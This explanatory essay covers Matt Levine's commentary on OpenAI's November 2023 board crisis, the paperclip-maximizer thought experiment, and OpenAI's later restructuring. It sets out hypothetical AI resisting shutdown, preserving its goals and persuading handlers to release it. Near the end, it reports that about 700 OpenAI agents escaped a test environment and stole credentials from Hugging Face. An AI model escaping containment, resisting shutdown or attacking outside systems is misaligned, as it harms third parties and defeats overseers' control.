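# Matt Levine on profit-maximizing corporations as paperclip maximizers and on OpenAI's board

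## What is a paperclip maximizer, and how was OpenAI governed in 2023?

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence that pursues the trivial goal of making paperclips without limit, and destroys everything else people value in the process. Philosophers and AI researchers use the idea to explain how a very capable machine could do enormous harm without being built to. Other writers have applied it to companies that pursue profit. The comparison drew fresh interest in November 2023, when the directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. They reinstated him within five days, and most of them left the board.

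Matt Levine writes Money Stuff, a weekday finance newsletter for Bloomberg Opinion. He was previously a mergers lawyer and then a Goldman Sachs banker for four years, and by 2025 he had about 500,000 readers, according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025). Levine saw OpenAI's board as a safeguard against commercial incentives. His interpretation rests on an old worry about machines with the wrong goal and on OpenAI's very unusual corporate structure.

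### Bostrom's thought experiment

The best-known version of the paperclip maximizer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Bostrom excluded corporations from the definition. He wrote that they can do things no single person can, but they are not integrated enough to count as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human being.

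The experiment starts from Bostrom's view that there is no reason to assume a sufficiently clever being would want sensible things. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to rebel, or it might have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. AI researchers now call this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that you can infer little about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. In Bostrom's story, a well-meaning team of programmers gives the system its paperclip goal by accident, through a big mistake in the design.

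The goal of making "as many as possible" has no natural end, unlike an order for a thousand paperclips. However many paperclips exist, one more is always better, so no amount of metal or land is too much to use in making them.

Making more paperclips requires more material and more factories, so the machine has a reason to acquire them. In Bostrom's example, it turns first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off, because then it would make fewer paperclips. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" to describe how agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and surviving.

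They will also tend to want to keep their goals, as Bostrom argued. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it could turn itself into an agent that wants Y instead. It judges that option, like any other, by how much X will result. An agent that wants Y will probably bring about less X, so the original agent declines to change. Bostrom meant this partly as reassurance, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly would have no reason to stop being friendly. But the argument works for any X, so a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to stop wanting paperclips either. He exempted humans, whose competing drives and ideals may not add up to a single top goal. That exemption matters for anyone extending the idea to companies, because companies are made up of people.

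This would be dangerous only if the machine were powerful. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to block its goal. Even on an isolated computer where it could communicate only by text, it might persuade its handlers to let it out.

The machine in the story doesn't need to hate people to kill them. They die because their bodies and their planet consist of usable material and the goal assigns no value to their lives. Paperclips suit the story because they carry little emotional weight, but the same thing can happen with a goal that nobody would call silly. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in an online reference work by AI safety researchers, describes a machine whose only goal is to eliminate cancer, which it could achieve by instantly vaporizing every human being.

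The Alignment Forum entry credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with first mentioning the paperclip maximizer. Many readers take it as a warning that people may give a machine the wrong instructions. Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different failure in mind, in which people ask for something reasonable but the machine's internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal that nobody requested. Comparisons with companies mostly rely on the first reading, since people deliberately choose profit as a target.

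### Profit as a target

Profit maximization means running a business in the way that leaves the largest gap between revenue and costs. Suppose a bakery spends $2 on each loaf. At a price of $4 it sells 200 loaves a day and makes a profit of $400. At $6 it sells 150 and makes $600, and at $8 it sells 90 and makes $540. An owner who maximizes profit charges $6. This calculation doesn't count the loss to the fifty people who would have bought bread at $4 but now go without.

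Profit can therefore serve as a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people care about. Customers pay for bread because they want it, so a bakery's profit partly measures how well it feeds the neighborhood. Similarly, parents want their children to learn, but learning is hard to observe, so officials judge schools by test scores. Scores and learning rise together until teachers begin to drill old exam papers. The Alignment Forum entry gives the AI example of a machine that must increase the number of smiles, as a measure of happiness, and does so by rearranging people's faces.

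Alignment means making an agent's actual goals match what the people it serves want. A taxi passenger wants to reach the airport soon, but a driver on a meter earns more by taking a longer route. A fixed fare brings their interests closer because the driver no longer gains from a detour. It doesn't make the driver care about the passenger's flight, however, and it may tempt the driver to speed.

Economists have long studied the human version of this problem. When people hired to serve a goal pursue their own interests instead, economists call the resulting losses agency costs. Suppose a homeowner promises an estate agent 3 percent of the sale price. Waiting another month would bring an offer $10,000 higher, but the agent would receive only $300 of it. The agent would rather close now and urges the owner to sell, so the owner gives up $9,700 and may never find out.

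### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Computing power cost far more than its founders had planned. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still put the mission first (OpenAI, 2019). So it set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times the original stake for the first round of investors, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

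In the same announcement, which introduced its for-profit arm, OpenAI listed the dangers it saw in AGI. One was machines that pursue goals their operators have misspecified, which is the paperclip problem. Another was an "out-of-control economy" that grows without making human lives better.

By 2023 OpenAI had several legal layers, with a charity, OpenAI, Inc., and its board of directors at the top. The charity wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which set the strategy and directed the daily running of the for-profit business in which investors held their interests. A majority of the charity's directors could therefore decide who ran ChatGPT. This arrangement lasted until 28 October 2025, when OpenAI adopted the one it now describes in *Our structure*.

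Microsoft was by far the most important investor. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority later examined the relationship, and its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the terms. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, about $13 billion in total. In return it received a capped share of any profits and an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, with an exception for AGI. It was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing. Its voting rights covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor, and it had no right to appoint a director at any level. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to name a director of the charity, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the provision.

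Other backers, including the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital, were in a similar position. They had a claim on one subsidiary's profits, up to a limit, instead of conventional shares, according to OODA Loop's summary of Financial Times reporting.

OpenAI disclosed this to its investors. *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, in the technology newsletter Stratechery, reproduced a passage from the for-profit company's operating agreement that put the duty to the mission before any obligation to generate a profit. Under the agreement, the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one. It could put all its cash into research and owe investors nothing. OpenAI went further on its website and advised investors to regard their money as a donation, as heise online's *Investments are donations* reported.

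Shareholders in an ordinary company can usually vote out its directors. OpenAI's investors could not, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, published in Fortune during the crisis. Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

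Microsoft also had influence beyond its formal rights. It acknowledged to the British regulator that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and Confino pointed out that it could threaten to withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on.

At the start of November 2023, the charity's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity in OpenAI. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

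### From the firing to the return

Times of day are in US Pacific time, and the order of events follows the Competition and Markets Authority except where another source appears.

- Friday, 17 November. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman from the board. In its public statement, which OpenAI (2023) posted the same day, the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. The board had meant Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported.

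- Sunday, 19 November. Altman went back to OpenAI's headquarters, amid reports that he was negotiating his return. That night the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. At 11:53 p.m. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research unit, together with colleagues from OpenAI.

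- Monday, 20 November. OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board. They told the directors that "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", in the text that appeared in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was one of them. He apologized publicly for his part in the firing, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out. Some investors were meanwhile looking for legal means to force the board's hand.

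- Tuesday, 21 November. At 6:31 a.m. Microsoft confirmed in public that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. At 10:03 p.m. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would lead it, PBS reported, and the other members would be the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

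- Wednesday, 22 November. On the US East Coast it was already past one in the morning when the announcement came, so many accounts give this as the date of Altman's return.

The changes took formal effect on 29 November. That day OpenAI published a message from Altman telling the staff that the company had not lost a single employee, and one from Taylor promising an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft was to have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman did not get his seat back at that stage, and D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors from the beginning of the month who was still on the board.

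## How did Levine read the fight over OpenAI, and was he right?

Levine published his first column about the crisis on Monday, 20 November 2023, while OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave and nobody knew whether Altman would return. He later wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) that he had always had "a dumb simple model" of the company, in which a nonprofit with a mission controls a business that raises money and sells a product. The weekend before his first column, the nonprofit and the business had conflicting aims.

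Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, reported Levine's main point. The board held all the governance rights and the investors held none, Levine wrote, "But they have the money." The directors could keep control of OpenAI's legal entities forever, but if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?" Most of the company's value lay in what its employees knew, and the charter couldn't force them to stay.

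Levine also imagined the board winning. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), the investors wail but have no legal recourse, and the board sends them a check for their capped return and goes back to working for humanity. Its carefully governed superintelligence solves everyone's problems, nobody needs Microsoft's products any more, and "capitalism came to an end." Levine was joking, but the directors did have the job of restraining a machine that might escape its makers' control, and to do that they had to restrain investors as well.

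In his column of 21 November, Levine argued that OpenAI's mission was to build AGI only if that was safe, so destroying the company could fulfill the mission. He reasoned that the people capable of building AGI first would be too eager to stop themselves, so a board of outsiders had to have the power to stop them. Still, he guessed that the staff were right in this case, and he noted that rivals would hire them.

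The first part of the argument is sound. A charity that exists to run a safe ferry does its job when it keeps the boat in port during a storm, even if the lost fares bankrupt it. But it achieves little if the passengers board a rival's boat instead. OpenAI's directors faced a severe version of this problem. As Ben Thompson pointed out in his newsletter Stratechery, Microsoft held a perpetual license to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, including the source code and the trained models. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue much the same work at one of the world's largest companies, without a charity overseeing them.

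### Did the board fire Altman over safety?

If the board was a safety device, it matters whether the directors fired Altman over safety concerns. In the statement OpenAI posted on the day of the firing, the board gave a different reason. It wrote that Altman's lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but offered no example.

*OpenAI's alignment problem*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, collected the explanations that other people soon offered. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this to mean the company was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told them that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Shear, the new interim chief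 executive, wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Neither Lightcap nor Shear had taken part in the vote. Shear's wording was also narrow, since directors can lose confidence in someone without a specific disagreement.

The journalist Karen Hao and a colleague at The Atlantic had interviewed current and former OpenAI employees. Hao described a conflict much closer to Levine's picture. She told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that the success of ChatGPT had driven two camps apart. One camp saw 100 million users as evidence of how much money the technology could make. The other saw people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. Altman and Brockman belonged to the first camp and Sutskever increasingly to the second. Yet Hao said she had "absolutely no idea" why the board had fired Altman.

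The review that the new board had promised supported candor as the explanation for Altman's firing. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it, and OpenAI released a summary in March 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and ruled out product safety, the speed of development and the company's finances as causes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

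This is the strongest evidence against a safety motive, but outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI never published the full report. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quoted at length from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 article in The New Yorker. Many current and former employees told the two reporters that they were shocked by the lack of disclosure. Some board members said that doubts about the report's integrity might require another investigation.

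Several of the people involved testified in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the directors had seen a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to their oversight. In one example, reported by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) for The Verge, she learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and the episode led her to think that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company.

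Sutskever's testimony was harsher. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman rejected these accounts and told the court he was honest and trustworthy. The jury threw out Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman had misled his directors.

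The directors who have explained themselves therefore agree with the original statement that the issue was candor. But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Farrow and Marantz reported that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman didn't mention this in many hours of briefing the board, and McCauley heard about "the breach" only when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. Neither episode is known to have decided the vote.

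Candor and safety are hard to separate on a board like this one. Its independent directors had other jobs and depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew. If he tells them that a model has passed its review when it hasn't, they can't judge whether the condition in the mission holds. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among such goals. Lightcap and Shear may well have been right that no particular safety dispute lay behind the firing, but the directors may still have acted to protect their ability to make safety decisions at all.

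Levine's reading holds up in that weaker form. The public evidence doesn't show that the directors were stopping a dangerous system, or that they thought OpenAI had built one.

Nor does it show that the directors meant to destroy the company. In their statement, they anticipated "a seamless transition" under Murati. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported WilmerHale's conclusion that they hadn't realized the firing would destabilize OpenAI. After Altman was gone, according to Reuters, they met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Sutskever changed sides to save the company. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). Levine was describing what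 the mission permitted, but when the directors faced the company's destruction, they took Altman back.

His case for outsiders also needs some adjustment. By Toner's account, the firing began when Sutskever, one of the people building the technology, came to her with his concerns. The outsiders had the votes, but they needed an insider to tell them what was going on.

Employees have also restrained OpenAI's leaders at least once. Farrow and Marantz described an earlier idea, known inside the company as the "countries plan", to raise money by playing governments off against one another. The executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. The staff's power to leave can therefore promote or undermine caution, depending on what the staff want.

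### Why did the board lose?

Altman has said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure. At the trial he clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successor, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. No court or investor overruled the directors. Even after Sutskever defected, the three who held out were a majority of the four still on the board and could have refused. They gave in because refusing would have left them little to govern.

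The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had invested alongside outsiders in the for-profit partnership, which was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, as *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explained. They had also knowingly accepted the cap and the nonprofit's control. But equity can't explain the whole revolt, because staff who walked out would have left their shares behind in a ruined company. Many of them also liked Altman, and Platformer judged that ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit "an afterthought" in their minds. Nobody can say how much loyalty and money each influenced their decision to sign the letter.

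Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. It meant 700 people could move together, keep their chief executive and go on using technology that Microsoft had already licensed. Otherwise they would have had to look for work separately, and some would probably have changed their minds. The testimony supports this explanation better than any other, since Sutskever backed Altman's return after Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most of the staff had threatened to go. Robertson and colleagues reported that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director close to Musk, recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control and found it terrifying.

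Computing power would have mattered most if the board had held firm. OpenAI had no other supplier, and much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment came as computing power, as Hao and Hendrix discussed. Microsoft hadn't yet paid out much of its commitment, according to Stratechery. ChatGPT was nowhere near profitable, and one former employee described OpenAI to Platformer as "a money incinerator". If the directors had won and the staff had left, the board would still have had to ask Microsoft for money and computing power the following week, so Microsoft didn't need to threaten to cut anything off.

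The board also failed to explain itself, which was the one cause largely within its control. It had Sutskever's 52 pages but gave the public only one sentence of explanation. Platformer argued that this silence let Altman become the hero of the story.

The board's opacity may also have lost it Murati's support. She said Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other, and Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The directors made her interim chief executive, so they presumably expected her support, but she soon wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had been opaque about the firing and had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

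### Was the structure at fault, or the board?

Thompson, writing on the same Monday as Levine, blamed OpenAI's structure. He thought the board was "doing its job", because its duty was to the mission and it could fire anyone it believed was failing that mission. But the board had no leverage, he argued, because OpenAI wasn't a for-profit company with enough capital to be truly independent. OpenAI needed so much computing power that it gave up its intellectual property to get it. He drew the general lesson that you can't organize incentives by decree, and that self-interest works better.

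That explains the dependence on Microsoft well, but it's less convincing about the staff. With $13 billion of its own, the charity could have bought its computing elsewhere and matched Microsoft's salaries, but the money wouldn't have made employees trust a board that wouldn't explain itself. And an ordinary for-profit company would have gained its independence by making its directors answer to shareholders, who had every reason to keep Altman. Thompson's remedy therefore ends the conflict by removing the safeguard. He did allow that the board might have had good cause, and he admitted he was wary of a story that fit his existing views so well.

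Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, drew a broader conclusion in The Jordan Times' *In AI, capital wins again*. OpenAI had raised only $130 million in donations in its first three years, against a goal of $1 billion, so it turned to private capital. The legal structure meant to protect its mission collapsed the first time the board used it against the chief executive. Pistor saw the same pattern in the asset manager BlackRock, which had promised a "tectonic shift" toward sustainable investing and then retreated. She also saw it in banks that states can't discipline for fear of capital flight. She argued that if states can't protect their citizens from capital, a small nonprofit "never stood a chance".

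Pistor is right that Microsoft had little need for voting rights. It mostly wanted OpenAI's products and the people who developed them, and it could get both without a board seat. But she said little about the employees, some of whom were also investors, and whose threat to leave forced the board to back down. She also wrote that a majority of directors had apparently fired Altman over conflicts between his ambitions and the mission, but the reason they later gave under oath was less grand. Murati's testimony also suggests that the directors' behavior mattered, which it shouldn't have if capital was always going to win.

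Levine's version is narrower than either of these and fits the events better. He asked how much power legal control gave the directors without the staff, which was the question they faced. Money mattered because it let the staff leave for jobs elsewhere. His guess that the staff were right looks weaker now. They signed their letter without seeing the evidence against Altman, and several senior colleagues have since repeated parts of that evidence under oath.

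Other directors could plausibly have won the fight that these ones lost. According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. It also found that the firing was within the board's broad discretion, though Altman's conduct did not mandate it. A more careful board could have secured Murati's public support first, prepared the staff and Microsoft, and published enough of Sutskever's document to justify the decision. Platformer cautioned against blaming nonprofit governance too quickly and pointed to Altman's part in the affair. He had been raising money for an AI chip company while running an organization whose mission was caution, and a chief executive who stuck to one job might have kept his board's confidence.

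Other charities control large businesses without this kind of trouble. Aspan cited two examples from Felix Salmon of Axios, the clothing company Patagonia and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In both, a nonprofit spends what the company earns, so it benefits when the business does well. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, might one day have to stop its subsidiary from selling its best product. Better preparation could have made this firing last, especially as the complaint was about one man's honesty. A board that wanted to halt a profitable system on safety grounds would be asking much more of the company's employees, who would lose money by agreeing and could take the work to a rival if they refused.

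## What became of the nonprofit's power over OpenAI?

The November 2023 crisis changed the nonprofit board's members but not its legal powers. The nonprofit still controlled the business, and investors' returns were still capped. Over the next two years, OpenAI abolished the cap and rewrote the nonprofit's powers, and Levine kept writing about the subject.

In June 2024, in a passage that Willison quoted, Levine recalled that OpenAI's purpose had been to build AGI safely, free of outside commercial pressures. Now, he wrote, "every once in a while it shoots out a new AI firm" meant to do the same thing free of the commercial pressures at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had left before the crisis, and Sutskever and Murati left later to start their own ventures. These departures weakened the board, which would need cautious people on the staff if it ever wanted to stop a product.

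### Microsoft's share of the profits

In October 2024 OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $157 billion and was planning to become a conventional for-profit company. *Who Owns OpenAI?* (Levine, 2024) discusses a question from The Wall Street Journal about how many shares Microsoft should get for the nearly $14 billion it had put into a nonprofit. The answer depended on Microsoft's existing place in a "waterfall", the finance term for a rule that pays claimants in a set order.

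In Levine's example, Microsoft gets none of the first $194 million of OpenAI's total profit, 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion, and 49 percent of any further profit until its payments reach a cap, which he assumed to be $137.5 billion. If OpenAI's total profit is $157 billion, Microsoft gets $12.98 billion from the 75 percent band and $68.36 billion from the remaining $139.5 billion, for a total of about $81.3 billion, or 51.8 percent of the profit.

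If OpenAI made $1 trillion, Microsoft would collect about $494 billion without a cap, but the cap would limit it to $137.5 billion, or 13.75 percent of the total.

Microsoft reaches the cap when total profit is about $272 billion, and it gains nothing from profit above that. Below that level, the cap doesn't affect what it earns from further profit. At $100 billion or $200 billion, Microsoft gains 49 cents from each extra dollar, so it has as much reason to push for more as it would with no cap. A capped investor is like a customer who orders a fixed number of paperclips instead of as many as possible, but this order was very large, and OpenAI was still losing money.

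The cap lowered the investment's value because people who buy into a company like OpenAI are paying for a small chance of enormous success. If OpenAI had a 10 percent chance of making $1 trillion and a 90 percent chance of making $100 billion, Microsoft would hit the cap in only one case out of ten, but the cap would still cut the expected value of its claim from $97.5 billion to $61.8 billion. Investors therefore had good reason to want the caps gone long before OpenAI had any profits to share.

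### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the charity as a minority shareholder that made grants in fields such as health care and education but had no control over the business. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, described it in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan and promised that the nonprofit would stay in control.

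The next day Levine predicted that OpenAI would get "a bit more normal". The new plan would give investors shares in place of their capped claims. Altman told staff that the charity would also become "a big shareholder", with a stake that independent financial advisers would support. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* forecast that investors would accept nonprofit control, and not ask for $26.6 billion back, in return for removing the caps.

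The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation. It received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that the Foundation also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and helping society cope with AI's disruptions.

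Levine's example roughly shows what Microsoft gained and lost. The last column assumes that Microsoft collects a flat 27 percent of all profit and that later share sales don't dilute its stake.

| OpenAI's total profit | Microsoft under the old terms | Microsoft with 27 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $17.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | $42.4 billion |
| $272 billion | $137.5 billion | $73.4 billion |
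| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | $270 billion |

On these assumptions, Microsoft does better under the new terms only if OpenAI makes more than about $509 billion. The charity made roughly the opposite trade. Under the old terms, it could expect little of the money if OpenAI was moderately successful and most of it if OpenAI was wildly successful. It now has about a quarter in either case, not counting the warrant.

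Whether that was a fair trade depends on how likely OpenAI is to succeed wildly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the charity's loss at more than $250 billion. He thought Levine's estimate of the cap had been too low, but he thought most of the money OpenAI might make would come from futures in which its profits passed $1 trillion. OpenAI had encouraged this view. Its president, Greg Brockman, once said that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world.

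The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, hired their own financial advisers and let the deal go ahead. But thezvi raised an objection that can't be resolved by a valuation. New investors may well have insisted on uncapped shares, he argued, but that was no reason to lift the caps on money that Microsoft and others had already invested. He doubted that anyone who had invested at a valuation under $200 billion would demand a refund from a company worth $500 billion.

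### The powers the Foundation kept

Before the restructuring, the charity could order the business to do anything. The Foundation now has two narrower kinds of power.

The Foundation holds a special class of stock, the Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and also let it remove them. The other investors can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but the Foundation chooses the replacement. These shares are separate from its 26 percent stake. Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still control the board.

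The other power covers safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to thezvi's account of the California agreement, the committee is also barred from considering competitive pressure or market timing. In late 2025 it had four part-time members, including D'Angelo from the old board.

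The two attorneys general made these powers a condition of letting the restructuring proceed. OpenAI agreed to about 20 conditions in all. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and the company must report every year on its progress toward the mission. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who were not on the company's board. OpenAI also kept its charter's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first.

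The Foundation lost its special claim on AGI. Microsoft's old license had excluded AGI, but the new terms let Microsoft sell products based on it through 2032. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". The Foundation also gave up direct control of everything outside safety and security. The company's articles of incorporation don't define those words, so a committee could read them very broadly or, if timid, leave most decisions to the company. Whitmer thought the outcome was better than the December 2024 plan but "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

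Elon Musk's lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI was entitled to make these changes. Shortly before the trial, Musk, who had given OpenAI about $44 million, asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award any damages to the charity. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can hold the company to its commitments.

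### How the Foundation has used its powers

Some evidence suggests that the committee does its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had held up other releases by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know which models were involved or why.

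A much harder test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. There had been warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed this kind of testing. OpenAI learned that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

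Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about those warnings. The committee can halt only what it knows about, and the old board had the same problem. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

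Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the deal. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent seat. The other nine directors can outvote them. Two bank executives who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are customers of OpenAI.

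The overlap does have one advantage, since a director who attends the company's board meetings hears far more about the business than the outsiders of 2023 did. But except on safety, the same director must also try to make the company more valuable. Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new board was pressing the company harder for investor returns and that there was little chance of another dramatic firing.

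The Foundation's wealth gives it a similar conflict. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Its grants that year came to about $41 million. If the committee blocked a major product and OpenAI's shares fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The Foundation could reduce this conflict by selling shares, since it doesn't need them to keep control.

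### Will the directors do too little or too much?

Many critics expect the Foundation to gradually give in to commercial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process amoral drift, and they first described it in companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it avoids pollution and $120 if it doesn't. A bidder who intends to pollute offers $110. A shareholder might happily give up $10 a share if her refusal alone would keep the company clean. But she owns one share in a million and can't affect the result, so she sells, and so does everyone else. Managers who see this coming may start polluting first, to keep the bidder away and save their jobs.

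A bidder couldn't take over OpenAI in this way, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that the pressure at AI companies comes instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large claim on future profits and whom the company can't do without. The chapter considers giving staff shares that pay out only if the company meets safety goals, but acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that some harms may appear long after the shares have paid out.

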